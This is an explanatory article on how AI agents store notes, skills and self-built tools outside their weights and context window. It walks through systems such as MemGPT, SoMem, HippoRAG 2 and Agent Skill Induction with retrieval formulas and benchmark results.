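# How AI agents store tools, notes and other information outside their weights and context window

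## What can an AI agent keep outside its weights and its context window?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or running code, and receives the results as additional text. In most such agents, the model's weights do not change as it works, but the agent can still carry information over to its next task by saving it. Agents save notes, web findings, logs of earlier attempts and programs they have written in folders, databases and code libraries, then read or execute those files in later runs. This material is called external memory, persistent state or non-parametric memory in the literature, though the terms differ slightly in what they cover.

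### Weights, context window and harness

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights are the numbers inside that function, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's knowledge of, for example, French grammar or the layout of invoices is spread across the weights, which makes a single fact hard to find or change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a country's new head of state to illustrate that adding one fact to the weights requires a developer to retrain or edit the model, either of which can disturb something else.

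The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. During a job, it fills with the user's request, the files the agent has opened, the results of its searches and the model's own output. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, assembles the context window, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, adds the results to the window and calls the model again. It also manages whatever the agent saves. The term is recent, and OpenAI uses it for the software around its coding agent Codex. Zhou and colleagues present their account of the harness as a synthesis of current systems rather than a settled definition.

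This arrangement explains why a new session starts empty. The model keeps no record between calls, and it seems to remember within a session only because the harness sends it the growing transcript each time. When the session ends, the harness stops sending that transcript, and the next session opens with a new window and the same weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the episodic design and lists what disappears with the transcript: the observations the agent gathered, the tool outputs it trusted and the sub-goals it gave up. The paper also notes that the design makes it easier to judge whether an agent will behave well, because nothing survives a task and a developer has to consider only the current prompt and tool calls.

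### A spreadsheet, two months running

Suppose a supplier sends a company its price list every month, and an agent cleans the file for the accounts department. One column gives the date each price last changed, and an entry such as 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March. Further down, the agent finds 17/02/2026, which only makes sense with the day first, so it saves a note that this supplier writes the day before the month. The prices have no unit, but a page on the supplier's website explains that they are per box of ten. The agent saves that finding with a link to the page. Finally, it writes a script that converts the dates, divides the prices by ten and removes duplicate rows. It checks the output and saves the script in the same folder as the notes.

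A month later the harness starts a new session. The context window holds the request and perhaps a list of the folder's contents, if the developer arranged for one. This time the file is short and no date in it has a day above twelve, so the agent can't tell from the file whether the day or the month comes first. The note supplies the order, which the agent would otherwise have to guess or ask for.

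The agent can use the saved finding without opening the link. It can open the link to check whether the supplier still sells by the box, and it must do so to read anything else on the page.

Running the saved script spares the agent from writing it again and treats both months the same way. A new script would probably be similar but might define duplicates differently. To run the saved one, the agent needs a machine with the right programming language installed and permission to run code.

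The agent still loses much of the information from the first month. Suppose it tried two other ways of matching duplicates before settling on one, and the user mentioned in passing that discontinued items could stay in. The agent saved neither of these details in the folder, so the second run starts without them. The model also hasn't become any better at spreadsheets. If a second supplier's file arrives, the agent has a note about the first supplier's dates and a script that may not work on the new file. And if the first supplier switches to writing the month first, the script will keep converting 03/04 to 3 April without showing an error message.

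### Where the term comes from

Non-parametric state is information that an agent has saved outside its weights and its active context window, in a place from which a later step or session can fetch it. ("Parameters" is the older and more general word for weights.) Taken literally, the term would also cover text in the context window, but the narrower sense is more useful. Ding and colleagues treat state that an agent writes but never reads as inert, and do not count an agent as persistent for having it.

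The vocabulary goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model of 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. They called the model's parameters the "parametric memory" and the index the "non-parametric memory". For a question *x*, a trained retriever picks the *k* most promising passages *z*, and the model, or generator, works out the probability of an answer *y* given the question and each passage. In the simpler of their two versions, the system adds these up:

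$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here η denotes the retriever's parameters and θ the generator's. The store enters the formula only through the passages *z*, so changing the passages can change the answer without changing η or θ.

Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leaders' posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They built one index from a copy of Wikipedia from each date and asked the same trained system who held each post. It correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12 per cent for one pairing and 4 per cent for the other. The passages were ordinary text, so a person could also read and edit them.

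It is less certain that they were the first to use the words. Their paper describes several earlier systems, including memory networks, as also having non-parametric memory. But later papers, such as *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025), trace the pairing of the two to them.

"Nonparametric" has an older meaning in statistics. In a parametric model, as *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) explains, the number of parameters stays the same however the data change. A nonparametric model's complexity can grow with the data. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) illustrates this with a model that sorts observations into clusters, infers the number of clusters from the data, and adds new ones as more observations come in. Such a model still has parameters, possibly a great many. An agent's store can also grow, but the agent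 literature uses the word to describe where information is kept, so a folder holding one note is non-parametric state even if it never grows.

### What agents store

Surveys often borrow their categories from research on human memory. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the working state of a current task, records of past episodes, general knowledge, and information about particular users, and they treat skills as a separate layer. Ding and colleagues' longer list also includes permissions, login credentials, and the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted. These three additions mainly determine what an agent may do and when, rather than what it can use in its work. Most of what agents save for use in their work falls into six kinds.

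| Kind of item | In the spreadsheet job | How a later run uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a past attempt | A log of the first month's steps, with the two matching methods that failed | Reads it |
| Fact | Day before month; prices per box of ten, with the link | Reads it |
| Lesson | "Compare row counts before and after removing duplicates" | Reads it |
| Task progress | "File cleaned; three prices missing, waiting for the supplier's reply" | Reads it |
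| Skill | Written steps for the monthly clean-up, including when to use the script | Reads the instructions and runs any code that comes with them |
| Self-built tool | The cleaning script | Runs it |

The first three differ mainly in how much of the original event they keep. A log records what happened on one occasion. A fact leaves out the occasion and keeps what was true, and a lesson turns that into advice for future cases. Lessons are the riskiest of the three to write because, as Ding and colleagues warn, a reflection on one failed run can become a rule that nobody has tested. Reflexion, a system from 2023, already stored written reflections on its failures and consulted them on the next try. Task progress differs from all three because it is meant to go out of date, as when the supplier replies about the missing prices and the entry becomes wrong.

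Skills and tools are easy to confuse, and the two surveys distinguish them differently. For Zhou and colleagues, a tool offers an operation, while a skill describes how to use the available tools to carry out a class of tasks: what to do first, what to try when a step fails, and when to stop. By this definition, a skill does nothing until the agent connects it to something executable. Ding and colleagues use "procedural skill" more broadly. Their main example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft and built a library of programs it could later call as actions. Under the definitions in the table, Voyager's programs are self-built tools, and a skill is the wider package, which may contain a tool or only text.

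A stored fact reaches the model as text, so the model may detect that it conflicts with the file it is working on. But a stored program acts when the agent runs it, and the model may see only its output. Ding and colleagues conclude that items that can act need stricter checks before reuse than items that only inform. Text can still affect what an agent does, though. For example, a note about a user's preferences can determine the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool, without this being obvious.

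### Borderline cases

A long prompt is mostly not memory, because the agent keeps nothing from it. A user can paste a year of correspondence into the context window, but the model can use it only until the session ends. Ding and colleagues exclude such cases from their survey for that reason. If the harness loads the same text from a file at the start of every session, the file is a store, even though the model sees identical words either way. Larger windows have made long prompts a more tempting substitute for a store, but the survey reports that on BEAM, a 2025 benchmark with 2,000 questions about 100 very long conversations, even models with million-token windows did worse as the conversations grew.

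A fixed reference collection, by contrast, persists, but the agent had no part in making it. Ding and colleagues exclude it as well, since the agent neither owns nor changes it. Their definition of a persistent agent therefore excludes the 2020 Wikipedia index, which popularized non-parametric memory. The index is still non-parametric state because it is stored outside the weights, but the agent's experience can't be added to it. The same is true of the supplier's website in the example, whereas the saved link and finding are the agent's own.

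An agent can also keep information in a shared codebase. When a coding agent renames a confusing function or adds a comment on why a test fails on Mondays, it leaves information that its next session will come across. Ding and colleagues count a coding agent with memory of a repository as persistent, because project conventions and earlier fixes shape its later edits. But the code is also the product of the work, other people change it, and most of it isn't there to help the agent remember. It seems reasonable to call the codebase a store to the extent that later runs learn things from it that they would otherwise have to work out again. Nobody can draw that boundary exactly. An experimenter who deletes an agent's notes but keeps its edited code has not given it a blank start.

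Saved neural activations are harder to classify. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, and a harness can save them and load them later instead of the text. Ding and colleagues describe one such system, ElasticMem, which retrieves memories from the model's own hidden state, and they discuss it alongside methods that change weights. But in terms of where the information is stored, saved activations belong with notes, because they come from processing particular material and can be deleted without changing the model. Unlike plain text, which Lewis and colleagues valued for this reason, a list of activations can't be read or corrected by a person. Another model generally cannot use it either.

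*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a memory that is parametric but separate from the original model's weights. A language model first reads retrieved evidence and serves as a teacher. Training then adjusts a memory module until the same model, with the module but without the evidence, makes predictions close to the teacher's. The module adds a correction to the score of each possible next token, and training leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In the reported tests, it turned 21 per cent fewer of the model's originally correct answers wrong than a module trained to imitate a retriever. The module counts as parametric memory because it holds numbers set by training, with no passages to look up. The case therefore belongs to the dispute over whether lasting improvement requires learning in weights at all.

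### Does a store change the task?

Zhou and colleagues build their review around an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who wrote about "cognitive artifacts" in the early 1990s. In his example, a shopping list changes the shopper's task from recalling what to buy to recognising the items on the list, without improving the shopper's memory. They argue that external stores do the same for language models. With a store, a model has to recognise and apply a passage that the harness has already put in front of it, instead of recalling the relevant past from its weights. Stored skills similarly let a model choose and follow an existing procedure instead of inventing one on every run. Zhou and colleagues call the general process externalization and credit it with much of the recent gain in agents' reliability.

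The spreadsheet script fits this description well. The note on dates fits less well because it adds information about the supplier that was never in the weights, instead of helping the model recall something. The 2020 experiments offer a closer match to the shopping list. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on a retrieved passage for the first token of each book title, but hardly at all after that. Given only the words "The Sun", the generator completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without retrieval. The title was already in the weights, and the passage helped the model recall it.

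The thesis is an interpretation of how agents work, not a measurement. Zhou and colleagues call their reading of skills "primarily theoretical rather than directly empirical"; they don't say this of their argument about memory, but it relies on the same analogy. To test the thesis, an experimenter would have to separate the effect of giving the model information it lacks from the effect of presenting information it already has in an easier form, and a good note often does both. The thesis also leads them to an expectation that is easier to test, that good retrieval should matter more than a large store, because a stored fact doesn't help the model unless it is retrieved.

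## How does an agent save something and find it again?

Saving an item and using it in later work takes five steps: deciding what to write, storing it, keeping the store usable as it grows (consolidation), retrieving the right item for a new task, and applying it. The model, the harness or a person can make the decision at each step. The model chooses an action, the harness follows rules in its code, and a person sets those rules or edits the store directly.

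### MemGPT, an early system

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from operating systems. A computer's working memory is small, so the operating system moves data between it and the much larger disk, and programs run as if the machine had more memory than it does. MemGPT treats the context window as the working memory and databases outside it as the disk. GPT-4, one of the models tested, then had a context window of 8,192 tokens.

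The context window has three parts: fixed instructions on how to use the memory, a small block of key facts that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70 per cent full, the harness inserts a warning, and the model can save what matters from the queue. When the window is full, the harness replaces perhaps half of the queued messages with a summary. The full messages remain in a database, which the model can search and read a page at a time.

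| Step | Who decides in MemGPT |
|---|---|
| Write | The harness saves every message; the model chooses which facts to save separately |
| Store | The developers, who set up the databases and the size of the fact block |
| Consolidate | The harness starts a summary at a set limit; the model can rewrite the fact block at any time |
| Retrieve | The model chooses when to search and for what; the harness limits how much comes back at once |
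| Apply | The model |

Packer and colleagues tested recall by asking questions about conversations of five sessions, each about a dozen messages long. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly on its own and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT. But on its own it saw only a summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. The whole history would have fitted into GPT-4's context window, since it came to about 3,000 tokens at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens a message. The result therefore suggests that a searchable record works better than a summary, but the test didn't compare searching the record with reading all of it.

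MemGPT became a platform called Letta. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several later systems that also borrow from operating systems, including HiAgent, which groups an agent's working notes by sub-goal.

### Writing and storing

The simplest current arrangement is a folder. Anthropic offers a memory tool for its Claude models, in which the model checks a directory before it starts a task and saves files there as it works. The model decides what to write in the files and requests each operation, but the developer's application carries it out, so the developer controls where the files are kept. An older version of Anthropic's documentation lists six commands: view, create, replace text, insert text, delete and rename.

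People can also decide which files an agent may write to. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share a store, and a company might let them all read one set of files but write only to the files of the user they are serving. In the spreadsheet example, the accounts department could keep its rules on discontinued items in a read-only file and let the agent write only to its notes on suppliers.

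Other systems decide what to save based on the agent's results. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores skills as folders of instructions and code. After each attempt, a language model judges the agent's answer against a reference answer. If the answer is right, the harness only updates the skill's success rate. If it is wrong, the system saves a general tip, and a model picks the skill most responsible for the failure and rewrites its files. If a skill has been used a minimum number of times and has failed too often, the system restructures it or creates a new one. A changed skill must pass an automatically generated test before it replaces the old version.

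Here the model chooses what to write, at times set by the harness. The procedure depends on a judge that can recognise a wrong answer, but ordinary work often has no reference answer to check against. The agent cleaning a supplier's price list would have to rely on a user's correction or its own checks, such as whether the row counts add up.

Another choice is how much of the original event to keep. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SoMem, a system that avoids part of this choice because its harness archives every interaction unchanged. The model then writes documents about people, projects and other topics, with footnotes that link each statement to the archived messages behind it. The model can still search the archive for anything it left out of the documents.

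Tests by Fu and colleagues suggest that the archive matters more than the model's documents. On LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, SoMem answered 88.96 per cent of 1,540 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.04 per cent when they hid the documents and to 80.32 per cent when they hid the archive. Neither drop looks like sampling noise, although each figure comes from a single run. They hid the material only at question time, so the test doesn't show what the model would have written if it had known there would be no archive.

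### Consolidating

If an agent only adds to its store, the store soon contains duplicates, scattered facts and several versions of the same note. Consolidating the entries reduces these problems but can lose information. In MemGPT, for example, the model writes each new summary from the previous one and the messages just removed from its context window, so a detail left out of one summary will not reappear in later ones unless someone mentions it again.

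SoMem lets the model reorganise its documents more freely, including by splitting broad topics, moving paragraphs and revising earlier statements. For example, when a meeting moves to another venue, the model revises the existing paragraph and cites both the original plan and the notice of the change. The harness periodically starts a reorganisation of the files that have changed since the last one.

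The harness also checks every edit before accepting it. The archive must be unchanged, every footnote and link must point to something that exists, and the dates must be valid. If an edit fails, the harness keeps the previous version. After accepting an edit, the harness uses ordinary code to rebuild a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent items from the revised documents, so the model doesn't have to correct the same fact in several places.

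These checks catch broken structure but not false statements. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a paragraph can cite a real message and still misreport it, and that a correct note can go out of date. The upkeep also costs money. Building the stores for LoCoMo's ten conversations cost $118.85 at the prices Fu and colleagues used, not including the cost of answering questions.

### Retrieving

How selective retrieval must be depends on the size of the store and the space available. As an illustration, suppose that a store holds 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each and that the harness can spare 10,000 tokens of the context window for them:

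$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{500 \text{ tokens per note}} = 20 \text{ notes}, \qquad \frac{20}{10{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

The system has to leave out 9,980 notes without reading each one closely. Four main designs do this, and many systems combine them.

**An agent can search files by name and keyword.** The model lists a folder, opens a file whose name looks relevant, or searches the text for particular words. BM25, a common scoring formula, ranks a passage higher the more often it contains the query's words, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the passage's length. Searching by name and keyword needs little preparation and works well for a supplier's name or an error code, but it works badly when the note and the query use different words for the same thing, such as "duplicates" and "repeated rows".

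The model usually decides when to search, but it has no reason to look for a note if nothing in its context window indicates that the note exists. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness" and traces it to systems that move too much out of the window.

**Search by embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes one for every stored item in advance and another for the query. A common score is the inner product of the two,

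$$s(d, q) = e(d)^{\top} u(q),$$

where *d* is the stored item, *q* the query, and *e(d)* and *u(q)* their embeddings. The harness multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and returns the items with the highest totals. The developer usually fixes how many, and the model may do no more than word the query.

An item on the right subject can still be the wrong one to use. *Memento-Skills* tested this with 140 artificial requests, each with one correct skill. BM25 ranked the correct skill first for 32 per cent of requests, and an ordinary embedding model did so for 54 per cent. Training the embedding model further, on requests that matched a skill and similar-sounding requests that didn't, raised this to 60 per cent. In complete runs, the three methods picked a suitable skill 29, 53 and 58 per cent of the time, and the agent solved 50, 79 and 80 per cent of the tasks respectively.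 The extra training improved the choice of skill by five percentage points but task success by only one. The agent also solved many tasks without a suitable skill, so a retrieval score alone is a poor guide to its performance.

Keyword search sometimes beats embeddings. Fu and colleagues tried both on 100 LoCoMo questions, allowing a single search of the original conversation, and scored 64 per cent with BM25, a keyword method, and 52 per cent with embeddings. Which does better depends on the embedding model and the material, so a developer would have to test both on the agent's own notes.

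**Linked graphs.** Keyword and embedding searches usually score each passage separately, so they can miss an answer in a passage that doesn't resemble the question. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The passage about Hort names his birthplace, Montebello in New York, but not the county. Embedding search found that passage, followed by others on Horton Park and Hertfordshire, apparently because those names resemble Hort's.

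The HippoRAG 2 system builds a graph in advance. A language model reads each passage and extracts short statements of the form subject, relation, object, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". Each subject and object becomes a node, and each relation becomes a link. The harness also links phrases with very similar embeddings and connects every passage to the phrases it contains.

When a question arrives, the harness uses embeddings to find the five closest statements, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining statements become the main starting points for a search of the graph. Every passage is also a starting point, weighted by its similarity to the question, but with much less weight than the phrases. If the language model discards all the statements, the system uses plain embedding search instead.

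The search uses an algorithm called Personalized PageRank, which imagines a walker moving at random along the links and regularly jumping back to a starting point. The scores **r** of all the nodes satisfy

$$\mathbf{r} = (1 - d)\,\mathbf{q} + d\,\mathbf{r}P,$$

where **q** gives the probability of jumping to each starting point, *P* gives the probability of moving from one node to another along a link, and *d* is the probability of following a link instead of jumping back. HippoRAG 2 sets *d* to 0.5. A passage scores highly if the walker often reaches it. In the example, the walker starts from "Montebello" and reaches the passage that places the village in Rockland County, which came third in the results.

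Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with other methods on seven sets of questions, using the same language model to write the answers. They scored each answer by the words it shared with the correct one, a measure called F1. HippoRAG 2 averaged 59.8, against 57.0 for the best embedding model and 38.4 without retrieval. On the five sets where the source passages were marked, its top five results included 78.2 per cent of the passages needed, against 73.4 per cent for the embedding model.

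Most of the F1 gain came from a few sets that required combining passages. Among these, the score rose from 61.5 to 71.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA but only from 75.3 to 75.5 on HotpotQA. Earlier graph systems, including the first HippoRAG (53.1), scored lower on average than plain embedding search. One change that helped was matching the whole question to statements, instead of matching only the names in it as the first version did. With the older matching, the share of needed passages in the top five fell from 87.1 to 74.6 per cent on the three multi-passage sets tested.

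Building the graph requires language model processing that embedding search doesn't need. For 11,656 passages, the model used 9.2 million input tokens and generated 3.0 million output tokens. GraphRAG, another graph system, used 115.5 million input tokens for the same collection. The tests used fixed collections of documents, so they measure how well the system finds information but don't show whether an agent would have saved the right information.

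Links are less clearly useful for an agent's own notes. When Fu and colleagues removed the links between SoMem's documents, accuracy on LoCoMo fell by 0.91 points, which is within the margin of error. A graph seems most useful when answering requires following a connection that neither the question nor any single passage states in full.

**Some harnesses give the model an index of the store.** The index is a short list of the store's contents, placed in the context window, and the model opens only the entries it wants. SoMem starts each question with a list of files, a short document of lasting preferences and some recent items. The model can then search by keyword or embedding, open a document, follow a link or check the archive, in any order. The file list reduces memory blindness because the model can at least see the names of files it hasn't read.

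SoMem made about five calls to the model per LoCoMo question. Much of what the harness loaded at the start was unnecessary. Removing the recent items cut the final request to the model from about 18,600 tokens to 8,300, and accuracy fell from 88.96 to 87.66 per cent, which was again within the margin of error.

Letting the model search repeatedly was more accurate than a single search, but it was expensive. In the 100-question test, SoMem scored 94 per cent, 30 points more than a single BM25 search. SoMem cost $229.73 to run on the full benchmark, while Mem0, a system that stores short extracted facts, scored 80.32 per cent for $6.75. Fu and colleagues calculate that a discount for repeated input would cut SoMem's cost to $96.33, still about 14 times Mem0's cost without a discount.

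### Applying

The model decides whether and how to use a note in its context window, and it may overlook the note or apply it to a case it doesn't fit. The model also decides whether to run a stored program and with what inputs, but the harness executes the program, and a person may have limited what the program can access.

*Memento-Skills*, drawing on an earlier paper called Memento 2, expresses retrieval and use in one equation. In simpler notation, it is:

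$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \rho(m \mid s, M)\, p(a \mid s, m)$$

The left side is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s* when its current store is *M*. On the right, *m* is one item in the store, ρ(*m* | *s*, *M*) is the probability that the retrieval method picks that item, and *p*(*a* | *s*, *m*) is the probability that the model takes the action when given that item. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each item and adds up the results. It has the same form as Lewis and colleagues' 2020 formula, but with actions instead of answers and a store that the agent can change instead of Wikipedia.

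The spreadsheet job shows why behaviour changes when only the store does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is reading 03/04/2026 as 3 April and that the store contains only the note on prices per box. That note says nothing about dates, so the model reads the date correctly half the time, and the policy gives the action a probability of 0.5. Now the agent saves the note that this supplier writes the day first. If retrieval picks the new note with probability 0.8, and the model then reads the date correctly with probability 0.95, the result is

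$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

The model's weights and the retrieval method are the same in both cases. A wrong note could lower the probability in the same way. Even an irrelevant note could do so if retrieval picked it instead of the useful one, because the retrieval probabilities ρ must sum to one.

The equation describes how often each action would occur over many runs. On any one run, the agent retrieves something and acts on it without calculating the sum. The equation also assumes the agent retrieves one item per decision, while many harnesses load several notes at once. The symbol *m* could instead stand for a set of notes, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of notes.

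*Memento-Skills* also cites an upper bound on how far such an agent can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound depends on how much error the model makes in adapting the nearest stored item to a new task and on how often retrieval picks the wrong item. According to the paper, both errors should shrink as the store grows, since a larger store is more likely to contain something close to the task. But a larger store also contains more items that are similar to the right one, so retrieval errors shrink only if the retrieval method can distinguish the right item from the similar ones.

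The steps can also be multiplied together. As an illustration, again with invented figures, suppose that an agent writes down a useful lesson with probability 0.9. If it does, the lesson survives storage and consolidation with probability 0.9. If it survives, the system retrieves it for the right task with probability 0.8, and the model then applies it correctly with probability 0.8. The overall probability is

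$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.5184,$$

or about 52 per cent, even though no step fails more than one time in five. Perfect retrieval would raise it only to about 65 per cent. This is the chance that the agent uses the lesson correctly, and its chance of finishing the task may be higher because the model sometimes succeeds without help, as it did in the skill-selection test.

### Does a larger context window remove the need for a store?

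If the context window were large enough, the harness could load everything and skip retrieval, but it would still need a store to load the text from in each new session. Two sets of experiments are relevant to whether a larger window removes the need to select text, though neither compares the methods at equal cost.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept long inputs outside the context window during a single job. Their harness saves the input as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model little more than the input's length and opening words. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and sends pieces to further model calls. The model receives only the beginning of any long output, so the results don't fill its window either.

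They compared this method with giving the whole input to GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token context window. The method also used GPT-5 to direct the work, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to process the pieces. The scores below are percentages, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Task | Input in tokens | Whole input in the window | Input kept outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
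| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 (no cost given) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG: label and count nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The first two results partly reflect inputs that were too long for the window. The OOLONG inputs fitted easily, and GPT-5 still did worse than the new method when it read them directly. But the new method cost two to three times as much on those tasks, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the further model calls, the method scored 36.0 on OOLONG, below GPT-5 on its own. Keeping text outside the window doesn't help much if the task requires understanding nearly every line and the model can only search the text with code.

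They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the input either in the prompt or in a file. This comparison is cleaner because the agent and the model stayed the same. With the file, the OOLONG score rose from 40.2 to 48.0 and the average cost fell from $3.43 to $0.98. But when OpenCode, another coding agent, ran on the open model Qwen3-Coder, its score on the same task fell from 36.0 to 24.0 with the input in a file.

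The recursive method can also become slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but the average cost was higher because the model struggled to find an answer in a few runs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reported redundant calls, long delays and sharp increases in token use.

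These experiments concern one long input, which the harness can discard when the job ends. Fu and colleagues come closer to testing memory between sessions. They had GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, answer questions with either the full history of a user's conversations or access to one of seven memory systems, including SoMem. The same judge graded all the answers.

| Benchmark | Full history in the window | SoMem | Other systems that beat the full history |
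|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 84.22 | 88.96 | 1 of 6 |
| BEAM-100K | 50.92 | 54.02 | 0 of 6 |
| LongMemEval-S | 65.80 | 76.50 | 3 of 6 |

SoMem scored higher than loading the full history on all three benchmarks, but most of the other systems didn't on LoCoMo or BEAM. A store can therefore do worse than loading everything when everything fits in the context window. On LongMemEval-S, the better method depended on the type of question. SoMem scored 73.31 per cent on questions about time, against 42.11 for the full history, but 77.56 per cent against 92.31 on questions about facts that had changed during the conversations.

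The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. In a separate test on longer conversations, SoMem's pass rate was 69.29 per cent when GPT-4o-mini marked them and 84.14 per cent when GPT-6 Sol did. This difference is a reason to give little weight to a three-point lead, though it doesn't invalidate comparisons that use one judge throughout.

Loading everything may be best when the store is small. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the input outside the window consistently beat giving it to GPT-5 directly only when the input was longer than about 16,000 tokens, or some 30 notes of 500 tokens each. The 10,000 notes in the earlier illustration come to five million tokens. A window of 272,000 tokens could hold at most 544 of them, or about 5 per cent, with no space left for the task.

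## Do the tools that agents build for themselves help on later tasks?

Programs that an agent saved from earlier tasks can help it with later ones. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they helped mainly when the agent had tested them and the new tasks resembled the old ones. When models wrote skills for tasks they hadn't yet solved, their scores fell.

### Turning a solved task into a tool

The cleaning script from the spreadsheet job reads dates with the day first and divides prices by ten, which suits only the first supplier. To use it for others, the agent has to find the part of the work that will recur and replace these specifics with arguments, which are values it fills in each time it runs the program. The result might be `clean_price_list(file, day_first, units_per_box)`. In outline, the whole process is:

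```
after solving a task:
    steps = the successful steps, without errors and dead ends
    part  = a stretch of steps that is likely to recur
    tool  = a program for that part, with arguments for its specifics
    if the task still succeeds when the agent uses the tool:
        save the tool with a name, a description and an example

when a new task arrives:
    tool = the saved tool whose description fits best, if any
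    if there is one:
        run it with arguments from the new task
        check the result, and do the work by hand if it is wrong
    otherwise:
        do the work step by step
```

A tool that does nothing can pass a careless test. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this, used in Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a system for agents that operate websites. In one example, an agent opened a shop's list of reviews, searched it for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. A language model turned the agent's clicks and typing into two Python functions, one that opens the reviews and one that searches them for any term.

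ASI then rewrites the original run to call the new functions, and replays it on the website. The original run ended by sending "2" to the user, so a complete replay would give the right answer even if both functions had failed. ASI therefore removes the steps after the last function call and lets the agent finish the task itself. It saves the functions only if a language model judges the new run successful, the run called at least one of them, and every call changed something on the website.

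In *Voyager* (2023), a Minecraft agent saved programs in a library and could reuse them in a new Minecraft world. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one part of Voyager chose the next task, another wrote code for it, and a critic checked whether the attempt had worked. Voyager added successful programs to the library, where later programs could build on them, and used the critic's comments to retry failed attempts.

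*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) split the work between a "tool maker", which wrote functions, and a "tool user", which turned each new question into a call to one of them. Given a logic puzzle, for example, the tool user translated it into a list of conditions that the function could process. A third model, the dispatcher, checked whether an existing function suited each new question. If none did, the system set the question aside until it had collected enough similar ones to justify writing a tool.

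### Tools that agents reused

Wang and colleagues tested ASI on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent worked through the tasks in sequence and could use whatever it had saved so far. It never saw the correct answers, so it relied on a language model to judge which runs had succeeded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI completed 40.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 32.7 per cent for the same model without a library. This is a gain of 7.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 23.5 per cent. An earlier system that saved its procedures as written instructions completed 36.3 per cent.

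ASI differs from the earlier system in two ways, since it tests what it saves and the agent can run the result. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects on the shopping site:

| What the agent saved | How it used it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untested instructions | Read them | 32.6% |
| Tested programs | Read them | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as instructions | Read them | 39.0% |
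| Tested programs | Ran them | 40.1% |

Testing seems to account for most of the gain. Agents that could only read the programs often tried to run them and failed, which may be why agents did better when they read plain instructions instead. However, the tested instructions also came from programs with clearer boundaries between tasks, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of testing. The paper's main results also list the system with untested instructions at 34.8 per cent on this site, not 32.6, which would make the gain smaller.

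Running a program has a clearer advantage when a job repeats the same operations. Wang and colleagues designed some longer tasks around such repetition, so these tasks favour reusable programs. In one, the agent had to change both the billing and the shipping address after a move. The agent with ASI's functions took 4 steps, and the one with written instructions took 27. The agent without a library reached the 50-step limit before finishing.

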